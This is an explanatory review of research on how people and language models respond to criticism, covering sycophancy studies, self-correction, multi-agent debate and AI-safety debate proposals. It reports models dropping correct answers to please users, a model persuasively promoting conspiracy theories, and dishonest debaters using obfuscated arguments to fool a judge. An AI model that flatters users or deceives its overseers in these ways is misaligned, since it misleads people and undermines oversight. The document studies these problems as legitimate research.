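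People can seek agreement and still criticize each other's ideas. In *Argumentation and Explanation in Conceptual Change* (2009), Christa Asterhan and Baruch Schwarz studied pairs of students explaining examples of natural selection, a subject on which wrong intuitions are hard to correct. They report that students learned more when their conversations contained challenges and rebuttals, whereas building an explanation together without dispute did not predict learning. This is a correlation, and better students may simply argue more. Christine Howe, who researched group work in science lessons, similarly found that children could make progress after hearing reasoned opinions that contradicted their own, even if the group never settled the disagreement.

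These studies support Mercier's view that people argue best when they disagree but share an aim. However, they do not show that arguing to win makes people less accurate. A shared aim also did not prevent errors by Koriat's pairs, who were supposed to agree on an answer.

The tone of a chatbot's opposition may also affect how people respond. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, cite work by Tanprasert and colleagues in which a chatbot that argued persuasively encouraged self-reflection, while one that argued combatively led people to strengthen their counterarguments. This strengthening of counterarguments resembles what Edwards and Smith observed.

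Merely calling an exchange a debate seems to matter less. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand told some participants that they would be debating the language model about their conspiracy theory, the participants' belief fell by 11.9 points, compared with 10.9 points in the standard version. But the model was not told to argue more aggressively, so this tests the effect of people's expectations, not of an opponent who will do anything to win. When the researchers told the model to persuade people without facts or reasoned counterarguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. A single tailored message with evidence, without any conversation, had about 79% of the effect of a full dialogue.

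People may be somewhat harder to persuade when they know the other party wants to change their mind. *Just the Facts* found no clear effect of warning people about the model's aim, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a six-point reduction in persuasion. That result is therefore compatible with *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which found that disclosing persuasive intent weakened a chatbot's influence on all 60 of the British policy issues it covered, by at least two points on each. Disclosure helps protect people when the chatbot is wrong, but it also makes them less likely to accept its correct arguments.

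### Moving towards a false answer

Many of these experiments treat a change of mind as a success. Song and colleagues had 83 people use a chatbot to prepare for an online discussion. The chatbot opposed their views, reinforced them or presented both sides. Those whose chatbot opposed them changed their opinions more but trusted it less. Song and colleagues interpret the larger change as greater openness to revising one's view, but it could equally be greater susceptibility to whatever the chatbot argued, since the questions had no right answers to check opinions against.

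Persuasion most clearly harms accuracy when a speaker defends a falsehood. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A language model, permitted to lie, argued either for the theory or against it. It substantially raised belief when it argued for the theory and lowered belief when it argued against it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more when it had promoted the conspiracy. However, arguments against the theories produced more of the very large changes in belief.

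These participants were undecided, like many judges in AI debates, so the result applies to people hearing one advocate rather than people defending an answer. It shows that listeners without a strong opinion may be unable to tell a well-made false case from a true one. Instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, but this protection relied on restricting the speaker rather than on the listener's judgment.

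The covert chatbot of Velez and colleagues argued against each person's view, whatever it was. Suppose an opponent like this changes the same share *r* of right and wrong answers on questions that have a right answer. In the accuracy formula, *c* and *e* then both equal *r*, so accuracy changes by (1 − 2*p*)*r*. The opponent would help people who are right less than half the time and harm those who are right more than half the time, and a more persuasive opponent would do more harm. With *r* at 21%, someone who starts out right on 80% of questions would fall to about 67%.

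Opposition can still help such a person if she also hears the other side. In the experiments on promoting conspiracies, a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments, so the people who had been misled could evidently still respond to good evidence.

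## How language models revise their answers under criticism

Students who had solved a logic puzzle almost never abandoned their answer after reading an argument against it. Language models abandon right answers much more readily, sometimes when the objection contains no argument. They also correct many wrong answers, so the net effect on accuracy varies widely between models and questions.

A model revises an answer by responding to a text that usually contains the question, its first answer and some criticism. Researchers can therefore do things that are impossible with people, such as hiding the model's first answer from it or telling it that someone else wrote the answer.

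### Criticising its own answer

In the simplest procedure, a model answers a question, is told to look for mistakes, and answers again. It receives no new information and no hint about whether its first answer was right. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction.

Early results were discouraging. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 revise its answers to 200 school arithmetic problems, and the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. Reitich points out that these totals don't determine the correction rate. GPT-4 could have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and corrupted 8 right ones (4%), corrected all nine and corrupted 17 (9%), or done anything in between. When Huang and colleagues let it revise only its wrong answers, it corrected four of the nine.

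Newer studies count corrections and corruptions separately. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 models with publicly available weights. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, but for only 10 of 28 on school arithmetic. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on tasks including BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems; multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge; and SAT, which asks for a combination of true and false values that makes a logical formula true. Such a combination can be very hard to find but is easy to check.

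| Study | Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers corrupted | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 17% | 35% | 19% | +25.5 points |
| Zhang | Llama 3.1 70B, reading | 89% | 35% | 5% | −1.1 points |
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 76% | 74% | 0% | +18.0 points |
| Stav and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, open-ended BBEH | 81% | 9% | 0.5% | +1.4 points |
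| Stav and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.1, expert questions | 14% | 17% | 63% | +6.5 points |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still fell because it started with so many more right answers. DeepSeek's accuracy rose even though it changed most of its right answers to the expert questions to wrong ones. It had so few right answers to these questions that some were probably lucky guesses, which it would easily get wrong on a second attempt.

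Self-correction worked best on SAT, where a model can check its own answer. Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easy the answers to each type of BBEH task were to check. Accuracy tended to improve more on the types rated easier to check (rank correlation 0.65). People likewise benefit most from discussion when someone can demonstrate the right answer.

The wording of the instruction also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for reviewing the same first answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, but a neutral instruction lowered it least. When instructions pressed harder for a change, the additional changes introduced more errors than they corrected.

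Some of the gains may have little to do with criticism. An accuracy of 17% on school arithmetic is very low for Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that it did not work through the problems properly the first time. If so, a second attempt from scratch might have helped as much as a review. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* by comparing revised answers with fresh ones. In their main task, five models were given a maths question and an answer to it, and had to choose which of four explanations best accounted for that answer. Revising was no better than answering again for four of the models, and slightly worse for the fifth.

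Tao and colleagues also gave the task to people, with the same instructions. People's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88% when they revised, while the models' accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 points. On a second task, judging how many stars a film reviewer had given, people again improved and all five models got worse. The instructions were to agree or disagree with the earlier answer, which may have encouraged needless changes. Telling the models to revise only if they found a specific error reduced the decline on the film task but did not eliminate it.

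In a further test, the researchers truthfully told each model whether its answer was right. Models told that they were right kept at least 97% of their answers. When told that they were wrong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 37% of its answers and DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41%, but Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large corrected only 17%. Guessing among the other three options would have corrected a third. Being told that an answer is wrong is therefore not enough for some models to fix it, which limits what an objection without an argument can achieve.

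New evidence can reduce how often a model makes correct answers wrong when it reviews them. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) reports that a model reviewing its own speech transcripts from the text alone introduced errors into 13% to 32% of those that had none, for example by changing "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". When it was also given the recording, it damaged no more than 3% of them. It corrected fewer errors too, so the recording partly made it more cautious. But when it reviewed another system's transcripts, it corrected more errors and damaged fewer correct transcripts with the recording than without it.

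A model can also write the opposing arguments itself. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024), in *Let's Argue Both Sides*, took this idea partly from Mercier and Sperber. They had nine models write an argument for and against every possible answer, then choose the answer with the strongest case. The method beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning in only 42 of 81 comparisons and tended to help smaller models more. The researchers suggest that arguing for a wrong answer may lead a capable model to abandon a correct one it would otherwise have given.

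### Objections from a user

The second procedure adds an outside objection. A model answers, a user says something like "Are you sure?", and the model gives a final answer. Dropping a right answer to please the user is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they seem to want to hear. In 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues found that models often abandoned right answers when challenged. Much of the research that followed counted these cases but not the ones where a model corrected a wrong answer after a challenge.

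Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted both. Four small models answered multiple-choice questions and then received the message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Before giving a final answer, they could write a reply up to a set number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that models process. With the longest limit, nearly all of them had room to finish their reasoning.

| Model and test | Reply limit | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers corrupted | Change in accuracy |
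|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 96 tokens | 66% | 12% | 8% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 1,024 tokens | 66% | 43% | 14% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3 8B, general knowledge | 96 tokens | 70% | 22% | 13% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3 8B, general knowledge | 1,024 tokens | 71% | 43% | 13% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo 2 7B, school science | 1,024 tokens | 77% | 37% | 13% | −1.2 points |

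The longer replies greatly increased corrections, while corruptions rose much less or not at all. Lee concludes that short replies mainly hide a model's corrections and do not make it abandon right answers. OLMo's loss in the last row is small enough to be due to chance, but the accuracy formula predicts it. At OLMo's correction and corruption rates, an objection improves accuracy only if the model starts out right less than 74% of the time.

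It is doubtful that the objection caused the corrections. Lee took each model's first answer from the probabilities it assigned to the four options, before it had written any reasoning. The models therefore first reasoned in writing in their long replies to the objection. No condition gave them the same 1,024 tokens without an objection, so the extra reasoning could account for most of the improvement. The corruptions are harder to attribute to extra reasoning. Qwen3 4B gave up 11% of the right answers in which it had been at least 90% confident, although the user had offered no reason to doubt them.

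### One-sided arguments

An objection can also come with an argument. Two studies from 2026 tested such objections on questions without an agreed right answer, so they measured how often models changed their answers but not whether the changes were justified.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested models on 15 court cases on which the appeal judges had disagreed. Each model first decided a case from the facts alone, then received an argument for the other side written by GPT-5.1. The model either considered the case afresh with the argument included, or saw its earlier decision and received the argument as the user's reply.

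| Model | Changed its decision when considering the case afresh | Changed its decision when the user replied to it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 74% | 46% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93% | 69% |

Suttle and Lillis expected a model to keep a decision it could see. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen did, but the Claude models became much more likely to change their decisions, which Suttle and Lillis attribute to sycophancy. This is plausible, since an argument sent as a reply shows that the user disagrees. However, the second version of the experiment both showed the model its decision and had a user object to it, while the first did neither, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

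Persuasion may explain almost none of the changed decisions among the least persuadable models. When Gemini 3.1 Pro read the same case repeatedly without any arguments, it gave its most common decision only 92% of the time, so it might have changed 7% of its decisions even if the argument had had no effect.

A model may resist one-sided arguments because it holds considered views of its own, but if it seems steady when it hears both sides, it may just be unable to tell which is better. When Suttle and Lillis gave the smallest GPT-5 model arguments from both sides, with its reasoning set to the minimum, it favoured the stronger advocate only slightly, in just under 60% of cases. When they reversed the order of the arguments, it changed 58% of its decisions. When it heard only one side, it usually gave way.

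Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, tested whether the content of arguments affects a model's answers. The experiment used 30 contentious questions about history, politics and religion, and each argument was one plain sentence. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the chosen viewpoint on 3% of the questions when asked directly, and on 47% when it first read a list of arguments for that viewpoint. When the list came from a different question, agreement was 3% or lower. The model was evidently responding to what the arguments said, not just to the presence of arguments. The experiment did not compare sound arguments with weak or false ones, so it does not show how well the model judges them.

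### Several models and a vote

Multi-agent debate has no judge, unlike the debate proposed for oversight. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which several copies of a model first answer a question independently. Each copy then reads all the answers, including its own, and may revise. After a fixed number of rounds, the most common answer becomes the final answer. The other copies' answers may support or oppose a copy's own, so the procedure mixes both kinds of feedback.

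The alternative is to collect independent answers and take a vote without discussion. Voting works because random mistakes tend to spread across different answers. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, independently each time. A majority of nine such answers will be right about 73% of the time. But if the chance is 40%, the majority will be right only about 27% of the time, so voting makes a common mistake more likely to be chosen.

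Yilun Du and colleagues popularised multi-agent debate in 2023. According to *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), they found that debate helped most when the first answers were wrong in different ways. But early studies did not give the alternatives to debate the same amount of computation. *Statistical Scouting* also cites a 2025 paper by Choi and colleagues, which attributes most of the apparent gains from debate to majority voting. In *Statistical Scouting*'s own experiments, debate did only slightly better than voting on average.

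In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), researchers used 23 small models to compare debate with voting. Three models debating for three rounds produce nine answers, and when the alternative was a vote among nine independent answers from a single model, the advantage of debate disappeared. Discussion corrected more wrong answers than it introduced, but nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% before the exchange to 87.2% after it, then stayed level through five rounds.

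Debate can also do worse than having each model reconsider its answer alone. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) studied teams of identical small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Debate used two to three times as many tokens as having each model correct itself alone, but was never more accurate. Models adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time, whether or not it was right. Voting also discarded right answers. If the team had chosen the right answer whenever at least one model gave it, accuracy would have been up to 32 percentage points higher.

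More elaborate schemes sometimes beat a simple vote. *HCP-MAD* (2026) describes one that uses different models and gives some votes more weight. It scored 54.04% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 52.53% for a majority vote. If this was the common 198-question version of GPQA, the difference is three questions.

### Opposition, support and neutral advice

Few of these experiments compare opposing feedback with supportive feedback. The most direct comparison is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind and University College London. Models chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the questions were meant to be hard enough that they would get about three-quarters right. Each model then received advice, supposedly from another model, and gave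 a final answer.

The advice agreed with the model's first answer, disagreed with it, or gave no answer. It always included the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers hid the model's first answer from it in half the conditions. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions under every combination of these conditions. The table shows how often its final answer differed from its first.

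| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Almost never | Never |
| Neutral | About 12% | Never |
| Opposing | 85% | 39% |

The researchers also compared the model's confidence with the confidence it would have had if it had weighed the advice correctly. Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees. The chance that the model is right and the adviser wrong is 0.75 × 0.3, or 0.225. The chance of the reverse is 0.25 × 0.7, or 0.175. The model should therefore keep its answer, but its confidence should fall to 0.225/(0.225 + 0.175), or about 56%.

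When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence by 2.6 times as much as it should have, while supportive advice raised it by about 1.1 times the correct amount. If its initial confidence was below about 77%, Gemma switched answers more than half the time even when the opposing adviser was described as no better than chance. GPT-4o and a larger Gemma model also gave too much weight to opposing advice.

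Kumaran and colleagues did not report changes in accuracy, but their figures limit what those changes could have been. If 75 of every 100 first answers were right, at most 25 of the 85 switches made with the answer hidden could have corrected an error. At least 60 must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so accuracy fell by at least 35 points. With the answer visible, the 39 switches could have produced anything from a gain of 11 points to a loss of 39. These are poor estimates of what criticism normally does, because the adviser was fictitious. The researchers chose its answer to match the condition, regardless of the accuracy they claimed for it, so even a perfectly rational reasoner who believed that claim would have been misled.

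The experiment closely matched the opposing and supportive advice in source and length, and it shows that opposition influences these models more than support does. But the advice contained no arguments, so the experiment does not show whether models can tell good objections from bad ones. Tao and colleagues gave models supportive messages only when the first answer was right and opposing messages only when it was wrong, so their tests cannot separate the effect of the message from the effect of the first answer being right.

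None of these studies establishes whether opposing arguments make models more accurate than supportive ones. A sound experiment would start with both right and wrong first answers and randomly assign each one a supportive argument, an opposing argument or a neutral text. All three should be equally long and seem to come from the same source. The two arguments should also draw on the same facts, since otherwise opposing arguments might improve accuracy more only because they contained more information. Some opposing arguments would have to defend false answers, including when the first answer was right. The model would also need to be allowed the same amount of reasoning after each type of text.

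Controlling for the added material is important because it can have a large effect even when it isn't an objection. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already worked. The model broke 28 (8%) when it revised them without help, and 100 (28%) when it also received material that another model had produced to help it.

### Why models might differ from people

The most common explanation for why models give way to criticism is that developers train them on human ratings, and people like to be agreed with. Kumaran and colleagues think this may contribute but doubt that it explains the behavior fully. A model that simply tended to agree with everyone should give too much weight to supportive advice as well. The adviser in their experiment was also presented as another model, not the user. As a more direct test, they suggest running the same experiment on models that have not had this training.

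Making a model less likely to give way under criticism could also stop it from correcting itself. Lee adjusted the internal activity of Qwen3 4B so that it would stand by its answers. When the model had to answer without reasoning, the adjustment reduced its corruption rate from 6% to zero, but also reduced its correction rate from 14% to 1.5%. Some evidence suggests that corruption and correction are easier to separate when a model can reason at length. With short replies, internal patterns that predicted which wrong answers a model would correct also helped predict which right answers it would abandon, but with long replies they did not. Lee did not test whether the adjustment would preserve corrections when the model reasoned at length.

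Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. They have learned from the same data, so a copy that disagrees is less likely than a person to know something the other doesn't. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* partly tests this explanation. When the first vote was wrong, teams of different models overturned it 64% of the time, compared with 43% for teams of identical models. But a mixed team may also include a stronger model that corrects the others. Tao and colleagues found that on the maths task, only their strongest model, DeepSeek-R1, generally improved the other models' answers. Separating the two explanations would require teams of different models that are equally accurate on their own.

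A third possibility is that models have no lasting attachment to their answers, and so no reason to defend them. The evidence is mixed. Gemma changed its answer much less often when it could see that answer, even though seeing it provided no new information. The effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the answer had come from a different model. In an easy test where the researchers replaced Gemma's right answer with a wrong one, it usually rejected the replacement, so it was not just copying the earlier text. Models can therefore favour an answer because it is their own, much as people do. But the Claude models in the legal experiment gave way more often when they could see their decision and a user objected to it, so any attachment a model has to its answer can evidently be weaker than its tendency to defer.

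## How a judged debate is meant to favour the truth

The debaters in the oversight proposal are trained to win a judge's verdict, unlike the models in multi-agent debate. Training against an able opponent should teach a system to give answers that survive attack, and the hope is that these will be the true ones.

### Training two systems to win

Irving and colleagues want the two debaters to be about equally able, because a much stronger one might tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. The simplest way to match them is self-play, in which one model plays both sides and training reinforces whatever wins. Each debater's opponent then improves as fast as it does. Self-play had already produced very strong programs for Go and chess.

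Debate is mainly a training method. After training, a user can ask for an answer without a debate, and the answer should be good because the model has learned which answers win. People don't have to judge every training debate, since developers can train another model to predict the judge's verdicts. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) adds that debaters can anticipate human judgments from what they have already learned about them. The number of human judgments can therefore stay limited, however much computation the debaters do.

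In the original game, each debater chooses which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one. Each argues for whatever it expects the judge to accept, so this is neither sincere dissent nor assigned opposition.

Each debater must also stick to the answer it gives at the start. Irving and colleagues tried the game on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns to reveal. It identified the right digit for 88.9% of images when the dishonest debater had to name its false digit in advance, 74.4% when it didn't, and 59.4% when the pixels were random.

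### One path through the argument

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of an AI assistant that has to advise someone on where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The Alaska debater has no answer, so Bali wins.

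This exchange leaves out the heat, the jet lag and the cost of the flight. The possible debates about the holiday form a tree, which branches wherever a debater could have said something else, and the judge sees only one path through it. That path is evidence about the rest because the first debater was trying to win. If it is good at predicting which objections will work, and its best one failed, the others would probably have failed too. For example, if it had said that Bali is too hot, the second debater could have replied that the user prefers too hot to too cold. If the first debater had then said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, the second could have replied that it is January.

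A debater that changes its answer during the debate should lose. If the first debater had switched from Alaska to Hawaii after Bali was mentioned, it should lose even if Hawaii is the best destination, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska. In an ordinary conversation Hawaii would be a welcome suggestion, and Irving and colleagues accept that the rule is unnatural. But they are interested in what debaters do after training, when a good debater would have proposed Hawaii at the start.

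The single path is much weaker evidence if the debaters often overlook strong objections. The judge also needs something to check. For example, debaters can't usefully argue about how a coin landed if the judge never sees it.

The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. This is plausible because an opponent needs only one successful objection to defeat a false answer, but it may not be true of every subject. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises the questions of whether it holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

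### How far a limited judge could go

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program limited to quick calculations and give the debaters unlimited computing power.

On its own, the judge can settle questions it can work out quickly. With one adviser, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a sudoku. Adding an opponent who can object to the adviser's answer lets the judge settle harder questions, and so does each additional turn. If longer questions can have longer debates, then with ideal play the judge can settle every question in a class called PSPACE, which is roughly the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They include working out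 perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Say a debater claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The debater has to say how many of them are in each half of the range. The true figures are 15 and 10, so at least one of the debater's figures must be too high. Its opponent picks a half where the figure is too high, the debater splits that half again, and after about seven splits they reach a single number, such as 91, that the debater has wrongly counted as prime. The judge only has to check that 91 is 7 × 13. For the primes up to a billion, the debate would need only about 30 splits.

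Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, since no real system has unlimited computing power. Go is also an unusually convenient example, because a novice can count the score at the end without understanding the moves. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) acknowledges that few problems come in the form of a two-player game.

### Where psychology comes in

None of this depends on the psychology of reasoning. The judge in the theorem is a simple program and the judge in the digit experiment is an image classifier, so neither has myside bias or becomes more demanding when contradicted. The case for debate concerns how perfect debaters would play before a given judge, whereas the human experiments tested whether people improve their own answers after hearing an argument.

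Debate could therefore work regardless of what people learn from being contradicted, as long as the judge can check the last step of the argument. It could also fail with people who benefit from ordinary human opposition, because training might produce misleading arguments that no human opponent would think of. Irving and Askell have a similar worry that even if honest debaters win in tests with randomly chosen people, more practised debaters might learn to lie successfully.

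Psychology bears on the judge, who can make mistakes, but the formal analyses of debate largely set this problem aside. They treat human judgments as defining what is correct, so the human can't be wrong, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Their paper allows for human mistakes in a different setting, where one person checks the claims of a single AI system. More checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time and rejects the claim after one failure, a true claim has only a 60% chance of surviving ten checks.

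Belief bias is an obvious danger, because a debater may open with a falsehood that the judge already believes, and refuting it may require premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggest using panels of judges, selecting or training better judges, and finding out which questions people can't be trusted to judge.

A judge can also misunderstand the question. In an informal computer science debate that Irving and Askell describe, a lay judge believed the dishonest expert for this reason. The honest expert could easily have corrected the misunderstanding, but didn't know what the judge was thinking. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions in the next debate.

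One hypothesis is that debate amplifies the judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. Judges who can follow an argument they couldn't have produced, and who will give up a bias when someone points it out, should reach better answers than they would alone. But a judge who readily accepts claims that suit her prejudices will train the debaters to make such claims. Debate would then work for judges above some threshold of ability and do harm below it.

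A simple calculation shows why training could produce a threshold. Suppose that, on some type of question, the judge prefers the truth to the most convincing lie 51% of the time, and picks at random when both debaters are honest or both are lying. Telling the truth is then the better strategy whatever the opponent does. Against a liar, it wins 51% of the time, while lying would win 50%. Against an honest opponent, it wins 50% of the time, while lying would win 49%. If the judge prefers the truth only 49% of the time, lying is better in both cases. With perfect training, this difference of two percentage points would determine whether a system always tells the truth or always lies. In practice, a judge so close to chance would give a very weak training signal.

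Irving and Askell call the threshold hypothesis only an intuition. Debate may work partially over a wide range of judges' ability, or the threshold may vary so much that even strong judges fall short on many questions. Misleading questions like Koriat's, where the clues people share favour the wrong answer, are probably among the hardest. Irving and Askell called for experiments because nobody knew whether people were above the threshold.

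### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, the opponent wins because it knows which half contains the error. A real debater may know that an answer is wrong but be unable to say where the argument for it fails. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often exploit this in debates between people, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

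The simplest example involves a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but neither debater can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime. Since one of the factors must be smaller than the number's square root, this debater divides the numbers up to the square root into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but has to guess which. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the chosen range in two, the chance that the remaining range contains the factor after 20 guesses is about one in a million, so the judge will almost certainly end up checking a true claim.

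Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would make a debate fail, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. But they could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. It then supports that claim by repeating the process. Either the debater ends up defending something true, or it accumulates enough false assumptions that its answer follows from them.

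The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano drew up honest arguments that already had around 30 steps when less than half complete. If each of 30 steps had an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance of all being right would be only 74%. A dishonest opponent can therefore say that the argument probably contains a mistake somewhere, just as an honest debater says about an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that their earlier hopes for debate had been too optimistic. Judges could trust a large argument only if it was small enough for someone to find a flaw by searching, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

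One solution is to have the debaters write out the entire argument in a form people could check. For a computer program, they would explain how and why every piece of the code works. The honest debater would no longer have to guess where to look, but the debaters would lose the advantage of examining only one path through the argument.

### Rewarding honest uncertainty

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single path but changes what the opponent has to do. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. At the end, a human judgment replaces the estimator's probability. The prover's reward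 grows with the estimator's error, but only if the prover named the error's direction correctly.

The estimator therefore doesn't need to find a flaw. Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system can identify it. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points and the prover gets little reward. If the prover obfuscates again at the next step, the error shrinks to about one point.

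An honest prover can still win, but only with a stable argument, in which small errors in the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. Formally, an argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong. For example, if two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, about a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most studies do, so *ρ* is 4. If each study has a 2% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most an 8% chance of being wrong.

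But suppose that only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, so that one bad study is enough to reverse the majority. If each of the 50 has the same 2% chance of being bad, the conclusion could be wrong every time, because the errors might be spread so that exactly one of the 50 is always bad.

Stability affects the method's usefulness more than its safety. If a false argument is unstable, an honest estimator can still defeat it on average, but a true answer with only unstable arguments will also lose. Mathematical proofs are often unstable in this sense, because one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a language that a computer can check, and reserve this form of debate for messier evidence.

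Stability isn't the only condition. The prover has to know the answers to its own subclaims. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the bound on how much more grows roughly eightfold with each additional subclaim per step, so there can't be many. The guarantee also holds on average over many questions and not for each one. Finally, the proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but the procedure it uses to construct one needs access to the true answers, so nobody could actually run it. Whether ordinary training would find such an estimator is a separate question. (An early version of the main theorem was also wrong because of how it defined stability, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected.)

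A newer method removes some of these limits. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the opponent can either choose a subclaim to examine or win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a debater falsely claims that two-thirds of the published papers support its conclusion. At least a quarter of the papers it counts as supportive must be wrong or misreported, so an opponent who picks one at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a lie. If the argument has five levels like this, the chance of following a lie all the way down is at least 1 in 1,024. That chance is small, but repeating the debate a few thousand times takes far less work than checking everything, since 99 papers or subclaims at each level would mean about 9.5 billion items at the bottom.

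This method works for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. But it covers the same stable problems as before, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that returns answers. The obfuscated arguments problem therefore remains for true answers that have only unstable arguments.

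Debate may also be poorly suited to some of what AI systems have learned. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge reached by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by generalising from data. An expert may be right to be 90% confident because she has seen many similar cases, yet be unable to justify that confidence to a layperson in a written argument. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) similarly argues that AI's advantage over people probably lies less in computation than in learning facts that people haven't learned. If so, a theory about dividing long calculations into short ones leaves out much of the problem.

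### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

If debate does better than consultancy, this might seem to show that opposition helps more than support. But a consultant with a randomly assigned answer opposes the judge as often as it supports her. Suppose there are two possible answers and the judge initially favours the right one on 60% of questions:

| | Consultant defends the right answer | Consultant defends the wrong answer |
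|---|---|---|
| Judge favours the right answer (60%) | Support for a right answer: 30% | Opposition to a right answer: 30% |
| Judge favours the wrong answer (40%) | Opposition to a wrong answer: 20% | Support for a wrong answer: 20% |

The consultant would support the judge's first answer half the time and oppose it half the time, however accurate the judge's first answers were. Consultancy can therefore lower accuracy either by leaving the judge's mistakes in place or by talking her out of right answers, and the second is an effect of opposing feedback. A fair test of support would instead have the AI system always argue for the judge's first answer.

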